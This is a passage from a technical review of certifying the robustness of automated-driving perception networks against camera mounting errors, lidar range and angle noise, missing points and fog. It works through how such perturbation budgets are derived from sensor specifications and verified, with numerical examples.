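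By the same conversion, a rotation of 0.00025°, the MetaRoom competition radius, would move this camera's image centre by 0.004 pixels, one two-thousandth of the movement from a 0.5° yaw.

A calibration error, unlike camera movement, leaves the image unchanged, so a certificate for camera movement does not cover it. If the software has the camera's yaw wrong by 0.5°, a network that classifies single images still receives the same input. But software that combines the image with positions in space would place a pedestrian 50 m away 44 cm too far to one side, or project lidar points onto the wrong pixels. *MambaFusion* tests calibration error by altering the camera poses while keeping the lidar coordinates fixed. At 0.5°, the camera-lidar detector kept 96.7% of its original score, or 98.1% with a module that learns to realign the two sensors.

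### Why a ball of pixel values does not fit

Suppose the border of a sign is a sharp edge between grey levels 40 and 200. When the image moves by nine pixels, nine columns of pixels change by 160 grey levels. An ℓ∞ ball needs ε = 160 to contain the shifted image. That ball also contains every other image with values between 40 and 200, including a uniform grey square and a different sign drawn in the same tones. A network that gives every image in the ball the same label, as a certificate requires, must therefore misclassify some of them.

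The ℓ2 ball is no better suited to this disturbance. In a greyscale crop 64 pixels high, the nine columns contain 576 values, so the Euclidean change is 160 × √576 = 3,840 grey levels, or 15 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is five times the largest radius in the comparison by Cohen and colleagues. Expressed as a parameter range, the same disturbance is a single angle between −0.5° and 0.5°.

### Homography verification step by step

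Durand and colleagues turn such a range into something a verifier can process. They start from a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a road marking. When a camera moves, the old and new images of a flat object are related by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight:

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K₀⁻¹.

K₀ and K are 3-by-3 matrices that contain the focal length and principal point before and after the movement. R is the camera's rotation, t its translation, n the direction perpendicular to the plane, and d the plane's distance from the camera. From right to left, K₀⁻¹ turns a pixel into a line of sight, the bracket converts this into a line of sight from the moved camera, and K turns that into a pixel. Because t is divided by d, a distant sign hardly moves in the image when the camera shifts.

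To find the new image, they run the mapping backwards. For a pure yaw ψ, the pixel in column u of the new image takes its value from column

u₀(ψ) = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

of the original. At the centre column, where u = x_c, this is x_c + f tan ψ, which gives the 8.7 pixels calculated above. Interpolation between neighbouring pixels then gives the pixel's value at every angle, G(ψ).

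G is curved and has kinks, so the next step is to enclose it between straight lines. Durand and colleagues split the range in two, evaluate G at sample angles, and fit a line in each half that stays below the samples but as close to them as possible. They fit upper lines in the same way. But the curve may dip below the lower line between samples, and the bounds would then exclude images that the camera can produce.

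Lipschitz optimisation closes this gap. Let J(ψ) be the height of the lower line minus G(ψ), so that a positive J is a violation. If J cannot change by more than L grey levels per degree, then everywhere between two angles a and b

J ≤ (J(a) + J(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

For example, suppose J is −1 at one angle and −3 at another 0.1° away, and L = 40. The bound is −2 + 2 = 0, so the line cannot cross the curve between them. If the two angles were 0.4° apart, the bound would be 6, and the algorithm would divide the interval and check again. Once it has settled every interval, it lowers the line by the largest violation found plus a small tolerance (0.01 in the benchmark experiments, or about 2.5 grey levels). The line then lies below the curve at every angle, so the bounds are sound.

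L comes from the formula for u₀ and the largest brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. For the camera with f = 1,000 and an edge of 160 grey levels, L is about 2,800 grey levels per degree. Over a range of ±0.5°, each pixel passes over 17 pixels of the original image, and a pair of straight lines cannot follow every change in its brightness. Splitting the range into many narrow intervals and verifying each separately gives tighter bounds but takes more runs.

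In the last step, the verifier VENUS receives the angle as an input and the lines as bounds on each pixel's value. All pixels depend on the same angle, so the verifier retains most of the relationship between their values. Each pixel can still take any value between its two lines, so a proof may fail because of an image that no camera angle produces.

### What the method could certify

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three competition datasets under three rotations of 0–5° and three translations of 0–1 m. Under yaw, they certified 25% of the handwritten digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs for the main network on each dataset. They certified none of the traffic signs under any of the six movements. The verifier ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign cases, so some of those may be robust. Filling the image borders with reflected content instead of black did not change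 the result, so the black borders are unlikely to explain it.

They also tested a small network that decides whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. They certified 16% of test images under translations of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°. The network had no robustness training, and its images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking a 1,280-pixel-wide image with f = 1,000 to 32 pixels reduces its focal length to 25 pixels, so a 1° rotation shifts the image by less than half a pixel. If the runway camera had a similar field of view, the rotation proofs mostly failed for shifts this small.

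None of these ranges comes from a camera mount. For the competition datasets, Durand and colleagues estimated a focal length that made the angles reasonable and similar between datasets, so 5° in their results may not move the image as far as 5° would on a particular vehicle. Taken literally, 5° is ten times the drift that *MambaFusion* calls realistic. A translation of 1 m fits a change in the vehicle's position better than a loose camera. The ranges also extend in only one direction from zero, but a mount can turn either way.

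Narrower ranges are easier to certify. For the digits, the certified share rose from 25% at 5° of yaw to 76% at 1°. An engineer who has measured a tolerance of ±0.5° could enter that value and the camera's real focal length, and might get much better results than the published ones.

The flat-scene assumption limits the method more for translations than for rotations. If a camera 20 m from a sign, with trees at 100 m, shifts by 10 cm, the sign moves by 5 pixels and the trees by 1, which uncovers a strip of background that the recorded image does not contain. Durand and colleagues ignore this effect and assume that the lens distortion is known. Pure rotation uncovers nothing except at the image borders, and the formula is then exact for scenes of any shape. Since angular errors dominate the budget for distant objects, the formula is exact for the more important part of a mounting error.

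### Smoothing over camera poses

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) handles scenes of any shape by applying randomised smoothing to the camera's pose. The smoothed classifier returns the class the network is most likely to give when the camera moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ along one axis. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives the certified radius, with σ in degrees or metres.

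Smoothing over pixels needed a σ thirty times the camera's noise, because the noise is spread over thousands of values. The mounting angle is a single value, so σ can equal the budget. To certify ±0.5° with σ = 0.5°, the network must give the same class for about 84% of the random poses.

In a simulated room with 20 objects, the larger of Hu and colleagues' two networks reached a certified accuracy of 97% for yaw within ±2.5°, 82% for movements of ±10 cm towards or away from the object, and 71% for sideways movements of ±5 cm. These results are far better than the runway network's, but the certificates are probabilistic (99% confidence) and apply only to the smoothed classifier. To run that classifier, a vehicle would need images of the current scene from many slightly different poses. Hu and colleagues render these images from a dense point cloud, a three-dimensional model of the whole room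 made of coloured points. They also tried taking them by moving the camera on a real robot arm, which isn't possible with a camera bolted behind a windscreen.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, remove that obstacle by adding the random noise to the pixels again. They divide the range of camera movement into small steps and compute the image at each one. If the steps are fine enough, each pixel of an image between two neighbouring steps has the same value as at one of those steps. The squared distances from this image to the images at the two steps then add up to the squared distance between those two images, so the smaller is at most half the total. If the squared radius of the pixel-noise certificate at each step is at least half the squared distance to each neighbouring image, the certificates together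 cover the whole range.

The vehicle then needs only noisy copies of the frame it recorded, and the point cloud is needed only to compute the certificate. One version of the method needs only a point cloud from a single viewpoint, such as one from a stereo or depth camera, and an assumption about how closely the unseen points resemble the visible ones. The method reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected images that smoothing over poses required. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic certificates can be false positives. Its method, which still needs the dense point cloud, uses similar fine steps to give a conventional verifier linear bounds on each pixel.

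No carmaker will have a dense point cloud of every scene on public roads. A carmaker could make them for a few hundred test scenes, which may be enough because a certificate covers only the scene it was computed for.

### Camera and lidar together

A mounting error can also make the data from two sensors inconsistent. The closest certification work is *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that detect the car in front from a camera image and a lidar point cloud. It certifies them against rotations of that car by up to 30° either way, or changes in its distance between 10 and 15 m. These changes affect both sensors' data consistently, so the certificates do not cover a misaligned sensor.

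They chose 30° based on traffic, because cars changing lanes usually turn by less. They chose the distances based on the networks' performance, which was accurate for all of them below 10 m and dropped sharply at 15 m. In 53% of 62 simulated scenes with rotations of up to 30°, they certified that the box predicted by one fusion network, CLOCs, would overlap sufficiently with the true one. They certified that another network, FocalsConv, would detect the car in every scene, but could not certify the position of its box in any.

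The method can be extended to sensor misalignment because it needs only a program that computes the changed inputs. It adds Gaussian noise to both inputs, with standard deviations σ_x for the image and σ_p for the point cloud, and uses the median of the detector's confidence. The range is divided into steps, across which the image changes by at most M_x and the point cloud by at most M_p in Euclidean distance. Between steps, the median confidence cannot fall below the lowest value that the

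Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

quantile of the confidence takes at any of the steps.

Suppose a lidar turns on its mount by up to 0.5° in either direction, and 10,000 of its points lie about 20 m away. The image does not change, so M_x = 0. A step of 0.0025° moves each point by 0.9 mm and the whole cloud by 8.7 cm in Euclidean distance. With σ_p = 0.25 m, the engineer would have to check the 36th percentile at about 400 angles. At 1,000 noisy copies per angle, this takes about 400,000 network runs, compared with the 600,000 that COMMIT used per scene for car rotations. The guarantee would also depend on the assumption that the largest change within a step occurs at its ends, which Huang and colleagues checked empirically but did not prove.

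### Fixed offsets and vibration

A camera that leaves the factory with a 0.4° yaw error keeps that error in every frame until someone recalibrates it. Vibration also changes the angle from one frame to the next. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) plots the relative roll, pitch and yaw of two cameras mounted 1.2 m apart on a car on a highway, and all three vary significantly between frames. The angles are estimated from the images, without an inertial sensor, so part of the variation could be estimation error.

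The same standard deviation has very different consequences for vibration and for fixed offsets. Suppose it is 0.2° and the budget is ±0.5°. A normal distribution then puts 1.2% of cases outside the budget. If the 0.2° describes vibration, each vehicle exceeds the budget about once every 2.7 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the neighbouring frames may correct a wrong answer. If it describes fixed offsets, about 1 vehicle in 100 is always outside the budget and may have no valid certificate for any sign it passes during an entire drive. Averaging over frames does not help that vehicle because every frame has the same offset.

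Coverage of fixed offsets is therefore the share of vehicles whose offsets fall within the budget, and recording more frames per vehicle does not improve the estimate. If none of 150 vehicles had an offset outside the budget, the 95% upper bound on the share outside would be 2%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 vehicles, all within the budget. Carmakers that calibrate every car at the end of the production line already collect such data for new vehicles, but estimating drift in service requires measurements on older ones.

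Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, treat each run as one sample, which is the right statistical unit for a fixed offset. They simulate a robot arm with a fixed camera, draw one random camera pose for each whole run, and record the largest change that the pose causes in the arm's commands. They do this for 200 runs. With at least 99% probability, the largest change in a new run will not exceed the second-largest of these 200 values. The poses come from an assumed uniform distribution within ±1° and ±1 mm, so the 99% holds for real cameras only if their poses follow that distribution. A carmaker could instead use camera poses measured on real vehicles.

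Vehicles can also estimate and correct their calibration while driving, in which case the budget only has to cover the error that remains. But the correction can fail. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested automatic correction on driving data with artificial drift. A mild error of 1.25° grew to 6.2° or 8.1°, depending on which lidar points the method used, and a severe error of 7.5° stayed about the same or grew to 9.1°. With f = 1,000, an error of 6.2° corresponds to 109 pixels. A budget based on the remaining error therefore needs a check that rejects bad corrections, and the engineer should measure the error with that check in place.

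## Lidar range error, angle error and missing returns

A lidar produces a point cloud, a list of points in space, so its errors are measured in centimetres and degrees rather than grey levels. To locate a point, the lidar sends a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. If the light comes back after t seconds, the surface is at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond therefore puts the point 15 cm too near or too far.

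*Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (Goyal, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single-photon lidar. For each direction, the detector counts photons in narrow time bins, and the fullest bin gives the distance. In the simulation, a bin lasts 97 picoseconds, or 1.5 cm of range, and the detected pulse lasts about 350 picoseconds, or 5 cm. Sunlight and the detector's own false counts add photons to every bin.

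### Bias and scatter

A lidar's accuracy is how far its average reading lies from the true distance, an error also called bias. Its precision is how much individual readings scatter around that average. Averaging many readings reduces the scatter but not the bias.

Scatter depends mainly on N, the number of reflected photons the detector catches. Without background light, averaging the arrival times of N photons from a 350-picosecond pulse gives the range with a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm/√N. If the target fills the beam, N falls with the square of the distance. N is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and, for a matt surface, to the cosine of the angle of incidence (the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface). The following figures assume 100 photons from a bright surface at 25 m.

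| Target | Photons | Best-case scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Bright surface facing the lidar, 25 m | 100 | 0.2 cm |
| The same surface at 50 m | 25 | 0.4 cm |
| At 50 m and tilted by 60° | 12.5 | 0.6 cm |
| At 50 m, tilted, with a fifth of the reflectivity | 2.5 | 1.4 cm |

Tilt also lengthens the returning pulse. When a beam 4 cm wide hits a surface tilted by 60°, the range to the surface varies by 7 cm across the beam, which is more than the length of the original pulse.

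Bias can also depend on the surface. Some lidars record when the signal crosses a fixed threshold, and a strong pulse crosses it earlier than a weak one. A white car then appears slightly closer than a black car at the same distance.

Manufacturers condense all this into very few numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) quotes a range accuracy of 3 cm for the Ouster OS2, with a precision that varies with distance, and a distance accuracy of 5 cm for the Velodyne HDL-64E. KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, was recorded with the HDL-64E, but the KITTI paper gives the sensor's accuracy as 2 cm. None of these accuracy figures is quoted with a reflectivity, an angle of incidence or the share of readings it covers.

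That last omission can roughly double the budget. Suppose that 3 cm is the largest possible bias and that the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If an object has 1,000 points and at most one frame in a million may contain a point whose error exceeds the budget, the union bound gives a limit of 6.1 standard deviations, so the range budget is 3 + 6.1 = 9.1 cm. If 3 cm is instead one standard deviation of the whole error, the budget is 18 cm.

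### A budget along and across the beam

Range error moves a point along the beam, and angle error moves it sideways. The natural coordinates for the budget are therefore the lidar's own: the range r, the horizontal angle θ and the vertical angle φ. For each point, the set is

|r′ − r| ≤ ρ, |θ′ − θ| ≤ α, |φ′ − φ| ≤ α,

where ρ is the range budget and α the angle budget.

An angle error of α radians displaces a point at range r by about rα. If α is 0.1°, for example, the displacement is 1.7 cm at 10 m, 8.7 cm at 50 m and 17 cm at 100 m. A reader might use the OS2 figure to choose a cube that extends 3 cm from the point in each direction, but that cube contains this error only out to 17 m.

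A larger cube would contain the budget, but it would also allow range errors that the budget excludes. If ρ = 3 cm at a distance of 50 m and the beam runs diagonally between the x and y axes, a box aligned with those axes must extend 8.3 cm each way to contain the budget. It then allows range errors of up to 11.7 cm, almost four times the real limit.

Verifiers can avoid this waste. For small errors, the displaced point is almost exactly

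p′ = p + δr·u + r cos φ·δθ·v + r·δφ·w,

where u, v and w are unit vectors along the beam, sideways and upwards across it. At 50 m and 0.1°, the approximation is off by a fraction of a millimetre. Since the formula is a weighted sum, the verifier can treat it as an extra first layer of the network and take δr, δθ and δφ as the inputs, each with its own range.

An error that several points share needs only one verifier input, as a row offset in a camera image does. If a spinning lidar's angle reading is off by a constant, δθ is the same for the whole cloud. If each laser has its own range bias, the verifier needs one input per laser.

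The set applies only if the beam still hits the same part of the scene. This holds when only the reported direction is wrong, but vibration changes the real direction. If a lidar is mounted 1.8 m above a flat road, tilting a beam by 0.1° moves the point where it hits the road, 50 m away, by about 2.4 m. At the edge of a car, the same tilt can make the beam miss the car and hit a wall 20 m behind it. A change that large does not fit in a box of a few centimetres, so it belongs with the missing and spurious returns.

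### How detectors respond to errors of a few centimetres

Pham and colleagues built a framework, SORBET, to test whether errors of this size matter. They took 3,769 KITTI frames, each with 100,000 to 120,000 points, and altered them according to lidar manuals and earlier studies. They ran five detectors on the original and altered frames. Four came from academic research, and the fifth was from Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. An object counted as detected if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70% for a car, or 50% for a pedestrian or cyclist.

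The range errors were random shifts of at most 2 cm, drawn from uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distributions. Pham and colleagues applied them to the whole point cloud or only to the points on obstacles. In another version, all the shifted points on an obstacle moved in the same direction, which resembles a bias. The table gives the change in the number of detected obstacles when the shifts were uniformly distributed.

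| Detector | Random shifts, whole cloud | Shifts in one direction, obstacles only | 60% of obstacle points removed | One point in 10,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 3.4% | 20.8% | 0% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 11.7% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Voxel RCNN | 4.9% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| TED | 0% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Apollo | 6.5% | 4.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |

The highest figure, 23.5%, comes from lost points, not from larger shifts. Pham and colleagues removed 60% of the points on each obstacle to imitate a change from white to black paint. They could not find measured losses for each colour and material, so they relied on figures from one earlier study. They also tested a 67% increase in points, which had a much smaller effect. The two tests are not equivalent in size, because a 67% increase would reverse a 40% loss, not a 60% loss.

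Removing one point in 10,000 took at most two points out of each cloud. This still changed 245 of Apollo's detections, because Apollo adds up the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the region if the total falls below a threshold. PointRCNN's change of 17 obstacles is less convincing, since its count varied by four to seven between runs on identical input. The test was meant to represent false points, but it removed points instead of adding them.

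Uniform random shifts applied only to obstacle points had no effect on three of the five detectors, but two of those three responded to shifts of the whole cloud. The road and walls around an object evidently affect whether a network detects it. A certificate that perturbs only the object's points would miss that effect.

Gaussian or Laplace shifts of the whole point cloud, none larger than 2 cm, also moved 19% of PointRCNN's boxes by more than 10 cm. Pham and colleagues fed typical position errors from Apollo's detector into two programs that predict where other road users will go. Predictions from Trajectron++, a research model, mostly changed by about as much as the input. Apollo's predictor was more sensitive in a simulation with one other car. In one case, an error of 6 cm in one direction and 2 cm in the other, repeated in every frame, moved the last predicted position by an average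 of almost 22 m in the direction of travel. Pham and colleagues caution that such changes need not cause a wrong manoeuvre, because the vehicle keeps updating its predictions and plans.

They chose 2 cm over the 5 cm in the HDL-64E's specification, reasoning that larger errors would only make the results worse. The smaller figure is sensible for exposing a weakness, but a perturbation budget needs the larger one, because a certificate for 2 cm would leave out errors that the manufacturer's specification allows. The shifts in x, y and z also had the same limit at every distance, so they understate the effect of angle error far from the vehicle.

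Other robustness tests use much larger errors. *PointSlice* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 cm to each point coordinate. At 5 cm per coordinate, a point typically moves by almost 9 cm, more than four times SORBET's maximum. On the Waymo driving dataset, the detector's average precision for vehicles, which reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 80.3% to 77.5% at 5 cm and to 32.9% at 10 cm.

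The sudden drop may have to do with the detector's grid. For Waymo, the network first sorts points into cells 8 cm wide, and 10 cm of noise scatters points from a flat surface over several cells. On another driving dataset, nuScenes, the cells were 30 cm wide, and the score across all classes fell only from 66.7% to 47.6% with 10 cm of noise. Liu and colleagues describe the disturbance as sensor noise but do not derive the 5 cm or 10 cm value from a lidar. If a sensor's real scatter were between 5 and 10 cm, whether this detector was usable would depend on the exact figure.

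Detectors are similarly sensitive to point position under deliberate attack. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that move, remove or add points. For cars in nuScenes, moving points reduced the average precision of the detector CenterPoint by 66%, removing points by 15% and adding points by 4%. Recent detectors were as vulnerable as older ones. The attacks were optimized to find the worst case, so these results don't measure the effect of random lidar errors.

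### Missing and spurious returns

A norm measures the difference between two inputs value by value, so both must have the same number of values. A point cloud that has lost a point has fewer values, so no norm ball around the original contains it, whatever the radius. Moving the lost point to the lidar's own position would keep the number of values the same, but for a point 50 m away this requires a radius of about 50 m, and a ball that large contains almost any scene.

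Spurious points cause the same difficulty. Goyal and colleagues explain that when the true reflection is weak, the fullest time bin may come from background light. That light is equally likely to peak in any bin, so the resulting point can lie anywhere along the beam. Most measured ranges therefore cluster narrowly around the true distance, but a few are arbitrary.

A count is a better description of the few. In *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the distance between two clouds P and P′ is

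d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

where |P| is the number of points in P and P ∩ P′ contains the points that both clouds share. If a cloud of 1,000 points loses three and gains two others, the clouds have 997 points in common and the distance is 3. The perturbation set contains every cloud within distance k, wherever the changed points lie.

An engineer can derive k from a measured rate. At SORBET's figure of one false point in 10,000, a frame of 110,000 points would have 11 false points on average. If false points occur independently, fewer than one frame in a million has more than 30, so k = 30. For an object with 1,000 points, k = 4 is enough. Dark paint could remove 600 of those 1,000 points in every frame, so a sensible budget would treat it as a range of reflectivities or use a separate nominal cloud for dark cars.

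PointCert proves robustness over this set by voting. A hash function turns each point's coordinates into an effectively random number, which assigns the point to one of m groups. A base network classifies each group, and PointCert outputs the most common label. Adding or removing a point affects one group, and moving a point affects at most two. Suppose the network labels 300 groups "car" and gives 60 the runner-up label. Each affected group can reduce the lead of 240 by at most two, so the output remains "car" after any 119 removals or 59 moves, even if ties go to the runner-up.

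PointCert's guarantee is deterministic. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, PointCert certified the correct label for 79% of test objects when up to 50 points could change arbitrarily. An earlier method, *PointGuard* (2021), draws the groups at random, so its guarantee is probabilistic. In the same comparison, PointGuard and randomised smoothing certified no objects.

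Fifty points is more than the k of 4 or 30 calculated from SORBET's rate, so sporadic errors look manageable on their own. But every real frame also contains range noise. If each point moves by a millimetre, the original and perturbed clouds have no points in common, and d equals the size of the whole cloud. The hash function would also send almost every point to a new group. A realistic set must allow up to k points to appear, vanish or take any position along their beams, and all the others to move within their boxes.

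The voting scheme could be adapted to this set for a real lidar. The device records which laser produced each point and at what angle step, so an engineer could group points by laser and step instead of by coordinates. Range noise would then not change which group a point belongs to. A conventional verifier would have to prove that most groups keep their label when their points move within the boxes, and the voting argument would cover the k others.

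### How far point-cloud certificates reach

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point-cloud networks. It works on PointNet, a classifier that applies the same small network to every point and then keeps the highest value of each feature across all points. This maximum makes the order of the points irrelevant, but it is hard to bound tightly because it is taken over thousands of values. 3DCertify bounds it in groups of up to ten values and then combines the groups.

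Lorenz and colleagues scaled ModelNet40 objects to fit a sphere of radius 1 and let each coordinate of each point change by up to ε = 0.01. They certified none of the objects with conventional training. After training designed for provable robustness, they certified 91% of correctly classified objects with 64 points and 95% with 2,048 points. This training reduced accuracy from 86% to 78% for 64 points.

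To compare this radius with a datasheet, one has to undo the scaling. A car 4.5 m long fits in a sphere of radius about 2.5 m, and a standing adult fits in one of about 0.9 m. The scaled radius of 0.01 therefore corresponds to 2.5 cm for the car and 0.9 cm for the pedestrian.

| Lidar error | Scaled to a car | Scaled to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (SORBET, KITTI paper) | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| 3 cm (Ouster OS2) | 0.012 | 0.033 |
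| 5 cm (Velodyne HDL-64E) | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 8.7 cm (0.1° at 50 m) | 0.035 | 0.097 |

The certified radius covers only the 2 cm error, and only for the car. The comparison slightly understates the certificate's coverage, because the networks receive centred objects, and centring removes a bias that moves all points equally. Centring does not remove scatter, and the scatter budget of 6.1 cm in the earlier example is more than twice the certified radius for a car.

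Later verifiers have not closed the gap. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) reports average certified radii between 0.004 and 0.015 for simplified PointNets. It also covers the complete PointNet, which includes an extra network that turns each object to a standard orientation. The average radii for the complete network were far larger, for instance 0.374 for one version with 1,024 points, but the smallest radius among the test objects was 0.001. If the scale is the same as in 3DCertify, that is 2.5 mm on a car. A high average does not help the weakest objects, because a budget has to fit each one. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tests seven PointNets at a radius of 0.005.

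The networks are also small. A complete 13-layer PointNet in the study by Mu and colleagues has about 645,000 parameters, compared with 7.8 million for the Waymo detector of Liu and colleagues. One step of the search for the certified radius took about two minutes for a nine-layer network with 1,024 points. Classifying an isolated object is also easier than finding objects in a street. ModelNet40 clouds cover an object from all sides, whereas a lidar measures only the side facing it.

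*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes FreqCert, a method that sorts an object's points into 32 overlapping groups according to their role in its shape, classifies each group and takes a vote. The paper reports certified radii of up to about 0.12 on ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing. Its definition of robustness limits the movement of each point, but its theorems limit the Euclidean length of all the movements together, so the radius applies to the whole cloud. If the movement is spread evenly over 1,024 points, a radius of 0.12 allows each point to move only 0.004, or about 9 mm on a car with the usual scaling. Range noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm would have a total length of about 0.38, three times the radius.

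The proof of the stated radius also seems to need a further assumption about the base network. The theorems bound how many points can change groups, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that an unaffected group keeps its label. But the points in such a group have still moved slightly, so a base network without its own certificate could label the group differently.

Certificates are much stronger for errors shared by all points. Lorenz and colleagues certified 96% of correctly classified objects for any rotation of up to 60° either way about the vertical axis, and 59% for rotations of up to 5° about all three axes at once. A constant lidar angle error of 0.1° rotates an object by only 0.1°, far less than these limits. It also shifts the object sideways, but centring removes the shift. The part of a lidar's datasheet error that differs from point to point is therefore the hard part to certify,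 and an engineer who can show that much of the quoted 3 or 5 cm is shared bias will have a far easier proof. The camera-lidar certificates in *COMMIT* likewise cover movements of a whole car, not independent noise on its points.

### Weak returns that never reach the dataset

Goyal and colleagues point out that lidars usually discard readings without a clear peak before they output a point cloud. Widely used datasets therefore lack many of the least certain points, such as those from a distant pedestrian in dark clothes. An engineer who has no access to the lidar and estimates its noise from a public dataset would leave those points out of the estimate.

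Noise estimated from the remaining points understates the sensor's noise. Suppose 80% of returns have a scatter of 1 cm and the weakest 20% have a scatter of 3 cm. The standard deviation over all returns is 1.6 cm, but someone who sees only the strong returns will measure 1 cm. A budget based on 1 cm would be too narrow for a vehicle whose lidar keeps more of the weak returns than the lidar that recorded the dataset.

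If the vehicle applies exactly the same filter, the estimate of scatter is valid for the points that its network receives. But the filter also removes uncertain points, and they can't be counted from the dataset because a missing point may be a discarded reading or open sky. To measure the loss, the engineer can place flat panels of known reflectivity at surveyed distances and angles and record many frames through the vehicle's filter. The mean error gives the bias, the spread of the errors gives the scatter, and the share of pulses that produce no point gives the rate used to calculate k.

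Goyal and colleagues propose keeping the uncertain points and giving each a confidence value, the share of its photons that fall in the fullest bin. They use this value to improve detection, but a verifier could also use it to set each point's width in the budget, narrow for a clear peak and wide for a faint one, just as it could use a camera pixel's brightness to set that pixel's width. This would first require measurements on the panels to show how scatter depends on confidence.

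## Weather, light and wear, and how separate ranges combine

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can set a limit on fog, whereas no datasheet lists the fog that the vehicle will meet. If the vehicle must stop when visibility drops below 100 m, the budget has to include every fog with a visibility of 100 m or more. The engineer then has to convert this visibility limit into a range for a parameter that controls how fog changes the image.

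### From a visibility limit to a fog range

Fog scatters away some of an object's light before it reaches the camera, and it also scatters daylight into the camera. The standard model, known as Koschmieder's law, combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is a pixel's value in clear air, I is its value in fog, and A is the airlight, the brightness of fog too thick to see through. t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. It falls with the distance d, and falls faster when the attenuation coefficient β is larger.

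Meteorologists define visibility as the distance V at which t falls to 5%. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula V = −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. A minimum visibility of 100 m therefore limits β to 0 ≤ β ≤ 0.03 per metre. At 50 m, t is then at least exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, so an object keeps about 22% of its contrast in the thickest permitted fog.

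Suppose a sign 50 m away has grey levels of 40 and 200, and the airlight is 218. That fog changes the grey levels to 178 and 214, which shrinks the difference between them from 160 to 36. An ℓ∞ ball around the clear image would need ε = 138 to contain the foggy one, while the parameter range has to cover only β.

The fog model describes light, but a network usually receives processed values. If the camera applies gamma correction with γ = 2.2, the calculation has to convert 40, 200 and 218 back to light, add the fog and apply the gamma again. The sign's two values then become 195 and 214, a difference of 19 instead of 36. A fog range applied directly to the processed image would miss the thickest fog that the ODD allows.

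The same mistake distorts measurements of fog. Fitting the model to the sign's processed values would give β = 0.042 and a visibility of 71 m. Ding and colleagues ran a simulation 1,000 times with a true β of 0.025, and processed values gave a higher estimate than light values every time. Their stereo camera stores only processed images, so they measured its response curve in a laboratory with an optical power meter.

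### Distance and airlight

To add fog to a clear recording, an engineer needs the distance d of every pixel. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) reports a mean relative error of 15% for Depth Pro, a program that estimates distance from a single photograph. Since β and d appear only as a product, a 15% error in distance has the same effect as a 15% error in β. For an object at 50 m, it puts the remaining contrast anywhere between 18% and 28%.

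They also tried a program that fills the gaps between lidar points. Its mean error was only 5%, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, so more than a fifth of the clear sky would have shone through the fog. To set a budget, the engineer could use the lidar distances for nearby objects and set t to zero for the sky.

The airlight needs its own range. Mohamed and Huang analysed over 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two datasets and limited the airlight to between 0.64 and 0.86 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 163 to 218 grey levels. These limits are the averages of the two datasets, so many photographs must lie outside them. That is acceptable for generating training images, but a budget needs the spread across individual photographs. It also needs the exposure settings, because a longer exposure makes the same fog look brighter.

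The model is less reliable at night because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that a constant airlight, which the model assumes, is generally valid only in daytime. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simulates the whole path from scene to camera image, both under natural sky light and with such lamps. Its thickest fog has a visibility of 150 m, so an engineer with a visibility limit of 100 m would need new simulations.

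### How the model compares with real fog

A few studies compare simulated fog with fog chambers and more detailed simulations. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* tested a pedestrian detector in artificial fog and in fog simulated with Koschmieder's law. The detector's scores were 6% to 13% lower in the simulated fog, with the largest gaps for pedestrians carrying accessories. The simulation is therefore conservative for this detector, but it might understate fog's effect on another network.

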